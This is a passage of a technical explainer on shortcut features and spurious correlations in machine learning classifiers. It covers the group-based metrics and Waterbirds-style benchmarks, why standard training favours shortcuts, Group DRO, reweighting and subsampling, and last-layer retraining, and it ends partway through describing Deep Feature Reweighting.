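# Reducing a model's reliance on shortcut features while keeping its accuracy

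## What is a shortcut feature, and how is a model's reliance on it measured?

A shortcut feature is a property of an input that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but does not determine it. The features that do determine the label, called core features, keep predicting it when circumstances change. In most collections of bird photographs, ducks appear over water and sparrows over land, so a classifier can separate water birds from land birds in nearly every picture by the background alone. A classifier that does this will label a duck in a forest as a land bird.

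Medical and industrial models also rely on shortcut features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) collects cases such as diagnostic models that depended on hospital identifiers, and a quality-control model for sheet metal that relied on production speed instead of the relevant factor, the applied forces. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes pneumonia classifiers that detected the metal tokens in chest X-rays, which differ between hospitals.

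Shortcuts go by several names in the literature. "Spurious correlation" is the most common. "Clever Hans effect" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces. Some papers use "confounder", which has a narrower meaning in causal inference (a common cause of two variables). Steinmann and colleagues make a distinction that these names tend to obscure. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, which becomes a shortcut only once a model bases its decisions on it.

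Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. If someone wanted to classify habitats instead of birds, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the distraction. The images and labels don't determine which feature is the shortcut, so a person has to decide.

### Groups and accuracies

Most measurements use a framework that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied to neural networks. Each example has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the shortcut feature, such as a land or water background. A group $g=(y,a)$ contains all examples with label $y$ and shortcut value $a$. A group label is an annotation that identifies an example's group. Minority groups are those that are rare in training and in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

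Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $p_g$ is the share of the training data in group $g$, and $L_g$ is the mean loss in that group. A group with 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight.

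Write $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ for the fraction of group $g$ that the model classifies correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{average}}=\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g .$$

Some papers use the training shares $p_g$ as the weights $q_g$, and others weight all groups equally. The Waterbirds benchmark shows that this choice matters a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts, which total 4,795 images. The table uses these counts to compare two trivial classifiers, one that uses only the background and one that always answers "landbird".

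| Group | Training images | Share | Background only | Always "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average, weighted by training share | | | 95.0% | 76.8% |
| Average, groups weighted equally | | | 50% | 50% |
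| Worst group | | | 0% | 0% |

The background-only classifier gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right (95.0%) but fails on every image in both minority groups. If the groups are weighted equally, its average accuracy drops to 50%, so a Waterbirds average is hard to interpret without knowing the weights. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They then calculated the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

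The last column shows a weakness of worst-group accuracy. A classifier that always answers "landbird" also scores 0%, even though it ignores the background. A low worst-group accuracy can come from a shortcut, an imbalance between the labels, or a group that is hard to classify. Comparing groups with the same label is a more specific check. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) does this by subtracting the accuracy on a label's minority group from the accuracy on its majority group. This gap is 100 points for the background-only classifier on both kinds of bird, and zero for the constant classifier.

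These measurements all require examples in the minority groups. Ye and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, under which the same shortcut value must occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. They seem to be right about the concept, but if the correlation is perfect, the available data has no examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree, so worst-group accuracy can't be computed.

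### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on shortcut removal comes from four datasets, two of images and two of text.

| Benchmark | Label | Shortcut feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |
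| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | About 12,700 toxic comments with no such mention |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Its negation words are "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", which the dataset's paid writers used heavily when asked for a contradiction. CivilComments contains online comments, and its identity terms concern gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Its total comes from *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023). The size of its smallest group is calculated from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), which reports 148,186 non-toxic comments without an identity term, or 92.1% of all comments without one.

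The four shortcuts differ a lot in strength, which is easy to miss when papers list them in one table. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives the full group counts for three of the datasets. (Its counts for the two large Waterbirds groups each differ by twelve images from those above, in opposite directions, so the 95.0% is unchanged.) From these counts, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond. The best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, so a model cannot use gender in place of hair colour as it can use the background in place of the bird. Using gender mostly makes the model more likely to misclassify blond men. In MultiNLI only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, though 76% of those are contradictions. In CivilComments about 16% of the comments with an identity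 term are toxic, against 8% of the others. Waterbirds has the strongest shortcut of the four datasets, and it is also the smallest and the only artificial one.

Two problems with the datasets can make comparisons between results misleading. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains known labelling errors, which most papers leave in to keep their results comparable. They also point out that CivilComments has two versions. One merges all identity terms into a single shortcut, giving four groups, and the other keeps the terms separate, so worst-group figures from the two versions measure different things.

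Sagawa and colleagues supplied the early reference figures for standard training by fine-tuning ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, while worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The same models got at least 99.9% of every group right on the training data, so they had fitted the minority examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

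These figures are from 2019, and newer networks can perform better from the start. Holstege and colleagues found that DeBERTa-v3, a later language model of the same general type, has much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT on MultiNLI.

### Why standard training favours the shortcut

The training objective partly explains why a model relies on a shortcut. It doesn't specify which feature to use, and a shortcut that holds for 95% of the data removes most of the loss. But the core feature would remove all of it, so the objective alone doesn't explain why the model doesn't end up using that feature instead.

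The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Its effect on the core feature comes through the gradient. Take two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\gamma=y f(x)$ be the margin of an example, positive when the model is right and large when it is confidently right. Under the logistic loss, an example affects the weights in proportion to $\sigma(-\gamma)=1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. At the start all margins are near zero and every example counts with weight 1/2. Now suppose the network has learned to predict from the shortcut alone, with margin $+\gamma$ on the majority and $-\gamma$ on the minority, whose share of the data is $\lambda$. The remaining gradient towards the two features is proportional to

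$$\text{core: }(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-\gamma)+\lambda\,\sigma(\gamma),\qquad \text{shortcut: }(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-\gamma)-\lambda\,\sigma(\gamma).$$

The shortcut stops growing when its expression reaches zero, at $\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the minority share. By then, the core feature's expression has fallen from 1/2 to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. For Waterbirds, which has a 5% minority share, that is 0.095, less than a fifth of its starting value. For a 1% share, it is 0.02. The expression falls because the majority examples, which also contain the core feature, contribute almost nothing once the model gets them right.

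These expressions come from an idealised single neuron in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). The paper's main result is a proof for a whole network on an artificial task. Each input is a string of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they agree. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value, $x_3$, is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, and the remaining values are noise.

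The network has two layers with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on fresh examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that training goes through these stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as that neuron's output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The core weights grow at a comparable multiplicative rate, but the constant term that gets them going is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so they fall far behind. By the end of this stage the network's answer is $x_3$ on almost every input.
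3. For the rest of training the shortcut grows more slowly, and the large majority margins shrink the core feature's gradient exponentially.

With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, accuracy after roughly $\log(d)/\eta$ steps is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on the majority and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is a large constant. An earlier analysis had shown that the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no shortcut. So the network learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut also keeps it from learning the core feature in the usual number of steps.

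The assumptions are fairly strong. The learning rate must be far below $1/\log^3 d$, the starting weights (of size $\theta$) must be small, the width must be well above $\log^5 d$ neurons but at most polynomial in $d$, and each batch must be much larger than $d\log^6(d)/\theta^2$. The most important assumption here is that the minority share satisfies $\lambda\ll 1/\log d$, so it approaches zero as the inputs get longer. Only the third stage needs this condition, and no benchmark strictly satisfies it, since a dataset has some fixed share of minority examples.

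LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for a fixed minority share comes from simulations and the single-neuron calculation, and they call it preliminary. In runs with $d=100$ and ten neurons, a minority share of 10% still produced the stages above. With large enough shares, several neurons learned the XOR pattern around step 500. In the calculation, too, the core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut, but how quickly depends heavily on $\lambda$. Going from a 5% minority to a 1% minority slows the core feature's growth about threefold.

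A real network learns in the same order. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped a ResNet-50 after one pass through Waterbirds, it had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, not far from the background-only classifier. Label imbalance cannot explain the low worst-group accuracy, because with an average that high, the network must have correctly classified at least three quarters of the birds of the same kind over their usual background. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%. In the later passes, the network evidently learned more of the core feature and also memorised the few dozen exceptions, which the XOR network could not do because it never saw an example twice.

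For a linear classifier on top of fixed features, Holstege and colleagues give the bias an exact form. Gradient descent on separable data converges to the max-margin classifier, the smallest weight vector that puts every example on the correct side by a fixed margin. If one rescales all directions in the data to equal variance and writes $v_k$ for the classifier's weight along direction $k$, the quantity that training minimises is

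$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{s_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the original variance along that direction. A direction with 25 times the variance costs a twenty-fifth as much to use. If the shortcut lies along a high-variance direction, the classifier leans on it and fits the exceptions through noise. That shortcuts do tend to lie there is a premise that Holstege and colleagues take from earlier work, and the algebra does not establish it.

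Simplicity probably doesn't fully explain why models rely on shortcuts either. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models learned a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the core feature. They also cite work in which noise was the deciding factor. When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, the shortcut is the better predictor on the training data.

### Representing a shortcut and using it

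A network can contain information about the background without using it to produce its answer. Let $h(x)$ be the representation, the vector of internal activations computed from the input $x$, and let the last layer turn it into a score $w\cdot h(x)$. If the background varies along some direction $v$ in the representation, a linear classifier trained on $h(x)$ can recover the background. Moving the representation by an amount $c$ along $v$ changes the score by $c\,(w\cdot v)$, so if $w\cdot v = 0$, the background does not affect the score through that direction.

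Worst-group accuracy is computed only from the model's outputs, so it is evidence about whether the model uses the shortcut. It cannot show whether the representation still encodes the shortcut. If it does, a new last layer trained on skewed data could start using the shortcut again.

The same distinction applies to the core feature, but there it is disputed. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) explains that last-layer retraining, a popular method, is based on the argument that standard training already learns the core features well enough but the last layer weighs them wrongly. The XOR simulations are consistent with this argument when the minority share is large enough. The neurons split into one set for the core feature and another for the shortcut, and the shortcut set persisted even after the network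 had learned XOR. But that network had only ten neurons, and in the regime the theorem covers, the core feature is hardly learned, which would leave a new last layer little to use. Le and colleagues also found that models remained susceptible to the shortcut after last-layer retraining.

Methods for reducing reliance differ in whether they change the representation $h$, the last-layer weights $w$, or both. Retraining the whole network on reweighted data can change both. Retraining only the last layer changes $w$ and leaves the background information in $h$. Erasing the concept direction $v$ removes the component of $h$ along $v$, including any other information encoded in that direction.

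## What does retraining with labelled groups achieve?

If every training example has a group label, the obvious way to reduce reliance on a shortcut is to retrain the whole network and give the minority groups more influence. Researchers mostly do this by upweighting them, subsampling the common groups, or using group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which adjusts each group's weight during training. The retrained model can classify new examples without group labels.

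### Upweighting and subsampling

Upweighting multiplies the loss on each example by $1/p_g$, where $p_g$ is again group $g$'s share of the training data. The shares cancel, and the objective becomes the plain sum of the group losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_g L_g(\theta)$$

When each group gets equal total weight in training, one waterbird on land in the Waterbirds dataset counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues got the same balance by sampling from every group with equal probability.

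Subsampling removes examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then trains on the rest as usual. This shrinks Waterbirds to 224 images (four groups of 56) and CelebA to 5,548.

Either way, the background stops predicting the label, because half of the waterbirds, by weight or by number, now appear over land. Upweighting has the apparent advantage of keeping all the data, but this advantage can disappear in large networks. The early failure of Group DRO helps to explain why.

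### How Group DRO works

Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_{q}\,\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

The $q_g$ are group weights, which can't be negative and must sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the losses is largest when all the weight sits on the largest loss. The right-hand side is easier to train, since $\theta$ and $q$ can both move in small steps. The online algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues repeats these steps:

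1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's new weight.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the weight update in a form that covers all groups at once:

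$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}$$

With two groups weighted 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 1, the exponentials are $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ and $e^{1.2}\approx3.32$, so the new weights are $1.22/4.54\approx0.27$ and $3.32/4.54\approx0.73$. Only the difference between the losses matters. If the losses didn't change, a second update would give weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and a third 0.05 and 0.95. Normally the network starts to improve on the second group, the gap between the losses shrinks, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

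If the network can't close the gap between groups quickly, the group weights can collapse onto a single hard group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports this on small sets of CT scans with a large step size. One of its groups had five training examples. The paper adds a term that pulls the weights back towards equality. The 2026 paper on generative randomization describes Group DRO as highly sensitive to random initialisation and to noisy minority examples early in training, and its method keeps the weights equal for the first few passes through the data.

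Small steps were already an improvement on an earlier version of the algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found that version unstable in some settings. They also prove that if the loss is a convex function of the model's weights, the gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

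In a convex problem, some set of fixed weights always leads to the same solution as Group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem first. In a non-convex problem, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

### Why it failed without strong regularisation

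A large network can fit every training example. Once it has, every group's loss is close to zero, so the same network minimises both the average loss and the largest group loss. Every exponential in the weight update is then about 1, so the group weights barely change, and the gradients vanish too. The network's errors on minority groups appear only on new examples, which the training objective doesn't include. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that low training loss on a minority group doesn't guarantee high test accuracy there.

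Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing standard training with Group DRO under different amounts of regularisation, meaning any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They again used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With default settings, they trained for 300 passes on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. For early stopping, they trained for one pass on each image dataset and three on MultiNLI.

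They also tried a strong weight penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so discourages the large weights that a network needs to drive its loss to zero. They raised $\lambda$ from the ResNet-50 default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Average, standard | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, Group DRO |
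|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Default | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
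| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, Group DRO made no difference under the default settings. With a strong regularisation penalty, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points compared with standard training under the same penalty. The penalty prevented both methods from fitting all the training data, so each lost accuracy somewhere. Standard training lost it on the rare group, classifying only 40.4% of its worst group correctly even in the training data, compared with 93.4% for Group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of that difference carried over to new faces.

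Regularisation therefore helps only when the training objective protects accuracy on the minority groups. Under standard training, it lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, including from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds.

Two entries don't fit this explanation neatly. Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds under default regularisation, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this regime, but that is true only of CelebA and MultiNLI. The group weights may have helped on Waterbirds before the training losses fell close to zero. The other exception is MultiNLI, where the weight penalty didn't help BERT at any of seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, so the whole improvement came from early stopping.

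### Adjusting for group size

Even the regularised networks overfitted the smallest groups most. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land, but by only 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the number of examples $n_g$ in the group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

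The constant $C$ must be tuned. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group's training loss must therefore be about 0.23 lower than the large group's for the algorithm to rank the two groups equally. In standard training the term would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

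The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy barely changed. On Waterbirds, setting $C=4$ overcompensated, raising accuracy on the small groups but lowering it on the large ones.

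The group labels don't have to be perfect. In another CelebA run, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

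### Why upweighting fades

Fixed weights have the same problem as Group DRO. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the training data this effect had almost disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%, so the class weights changed the predictions no more than the starting point did. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, though the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the three or four passes normally used.

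For a linear classifier the reason is short. Split the weight vector into a direction and a length $s$, and let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$ when the length is 1. Once the classifier gets every example right and $s$ is large, the logistic loss on example $i$ is close to $e^{-s m_i}$. Now give the example a weight $w_i$:

$$w_i\,e^{-s m_i}=e^{-s\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{s}\right)}$$

The weight acts like a reduction of $(\ln w_i)/s$ in the example's margin. When some classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent keeps increasing $s$, so this reduction shrinks towards zero. The 62-fold relative weight on Waterbirds acts like a margin reduction of 0.41 at $s=10$ and 0.004 at $s=1{,}000$. In the limit, gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep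 learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal treatment that extends to deep networks.

This also explains an odd pattern in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect of the example weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Both are standard forms of regularisation, but only the penalty stops $s$ from growing. Byrd and Lipton considered the penalty an awkward way to control a model, since its strength determines how much the example weights count.

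Network size matters for the same reason. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths on CelebA with upweighting. The narrowest network couldn't fit all its training data and reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The wide networks fitted all the data and had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%.

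Fitting everything still leaves open which feature the network uses, and their analysis of a linear model offers an answer. Suppose the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example in which noise hides that feature, which is a constant fraction of the whole dataset. Memorising an example lengthens the weight vector, and the max-margin classifier is the one with the shortest vector that fits the data. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples among $n$ in all, a noise variance $\sigma^2$, and constants $a$, $b$ and $c$,

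$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\le a+\frac{b\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2}.$$

If minority examples are rare enough, a model has to memorise less when it uses the shortcut than when it doesn't. Upweighting doesn't change the number of minority examples, $n_{\min}$, or the total number of examples, $n$. But subsampling reduces $n$ by removing majority examples until minority examples make up half of the data, so using the shortcut no longer saves much memorising.

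The theorem requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a larger share than in any of the benchmarks. In simulations, a 90% majority was enough to produce the effect, which disappeared when the groups were equal in size. The prediction also held on CelebA, where a wide network trained on a 3.4% subsample of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten points above the best upweighted network.

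### How close does subsampling come to Group DRO?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues made the broadest early comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark and ran each five times. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with the earlier ones from Sagawa and colleagues (2019), who searched fewer settings and did not test subsampling.

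| Benchmark | Year | Standard training | Upweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2019 | 63.7 | 88.0 | – | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | 2021 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 2019 | 47.8 | 83.3 | – | 88.9 |
| CelebA | 2021 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 2019 | 66.4 | 64.8 | – | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | 2021 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 2021 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

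Averaged over the four benchmarks, subsampling came within 1.7 points of Group DRO with a small fraction of the data, and a pass took a median of 5 minutes instead of 39. It also depended far less on early stopping and strong weight penalties, as the memorisation argument predicts. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out both, subsampling lost 1.5 points, Group DRO lost 10.3 and upweighting lost 12.

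With the wider search, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, and Group DRO's lead shrank from 28 points to less than 2. On CelebA the lead fell from 41 points to 7. Much of Group DRO's apparent benefit on the image datasets seems to have come from comparing it with poorly tuned standard training.

However, that tuning also used group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

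The exception is MultiNLI, where Group DRO stayed more than 8 points ahead of every alternative. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for a shortcut that affects so few examples. Equalising the groups discards most of the pairs without a negation word, which the network needs to learn the task. Group DRO can reweight the groups by only as much as their losses require. The share of data kept can't be the whole explanation, since subsampling keeps under 5% of both MultiNLI and Waterbirds. More likely, a pretrained image network can learn from 224 pictures to separate two kinds of bird, while learning to judge whether one sentence implies another takes more than 9,126 examples.

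Upweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. In one pass over CelebA with balanced sampling, the network is trained on each blond man about 29 times but on fewer than half of the people who aren't blond. If training stops there, the rest of the majority has no effect on the model.

### Newer models and larger numbers of groups

Better pretraining has not solved the problem. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) tested CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions, by fitting a linear classifier to their features with standard training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.9% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 65.9% with the larger ViT-L/14. On CelebA, the larger model reached only 28.3%. Work on such models still uses Group DRO for comparison. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), for example, describes its method, which needs no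 group labels, as competitive with Group DRO.

Balanced sampling, the simpler method, seems to do better than Group DRO when there are more groups. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the two on five image datasets in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. Balanced sampling had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.1% against 85.7%) and on UrbanCars, which has eight groups (82.7% against 78.9%). It also did better on two new datasets for which they used a CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50: SpuCoAnimals, with eight groups (69.9% against 67.1%), and SpuCoSun, with sixteen (69.9% against 65.5%). They write that balanced sampling was ahead on all five datasets, but in their CelebA results Group DRO was slightly ahead (89.4% against 88.6%).

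On SpuCoSun, each label has three minority groups of equal size, yet Group DRO ended up giving them very different weights. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to one of them. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 29.3% and an average accuracy of 96.0%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. Balanced sampling lowered the average to 79.1% and Group DRO lowered it to 78.2%, much larger drops than on the older benchmarks.

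*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the objective to language models. It trains them on reasoning problems grouped by difficulty, so the results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

Group DRO can also leave the shortcut in the representation. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA with Group DRO and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They then froze the network and replaced its last layer with one trained on the original skewed data. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% of a network with standard training. A separate classifier could still recover gender from the Group DRO representation with 92.5% accuracy. Much of the gain on CelebA may therefore have come from the last layer, although the experiment doesn't test that directly.

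## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

If Group DRO's gain on CelebA came mostly from the last layer, retraining the rest of the network may be unnecessary. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that it is unnecessary, because standard training already produces good core features and the last layer gives them too little weight.

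### Core features survive standard training

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often a bird appeared over its usual background. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested each fine-tuned copy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

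| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% over the usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% over the usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% over the usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without any minority examples scored 38.4% on ordinary images. Without the background, it scored 94%, nearly as high as a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but it gave more weight to the background.

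The network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a made-up example, a waterbird adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest background subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and the network misclassifies the bird as a landbird. Replacing the forest with grey removes the −3, and the network classifies the bird correctly.

Kirichenko and colleagues also swapped the roles, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. When trained without minority examples, the network had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone, so it doesn't always rely more on backgrounds than on birds.

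It's less clear how much of this comes from standard training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy by fitting only a new last layer to balanced data, using an ImageNet network they hadn't fine-tuned. Without pretraining, standard training reached 6.9%, and a new last layer raised that only to 53.9%. Most of the bird features evidently came from ImageNet. CelebA is better evidence for the claim, because a new last layer raised a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%, while ImageNet features without fine-tuning reached only 73.1%.

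### Deep Feature Reweighting

The method that follows from this finding is Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data with standard training. This needs no group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, compute the representation $h(x)$ of each held-out example, and rescale each feature to mean zero and unit variance.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the held-out set by subsampling.
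4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this subset by logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

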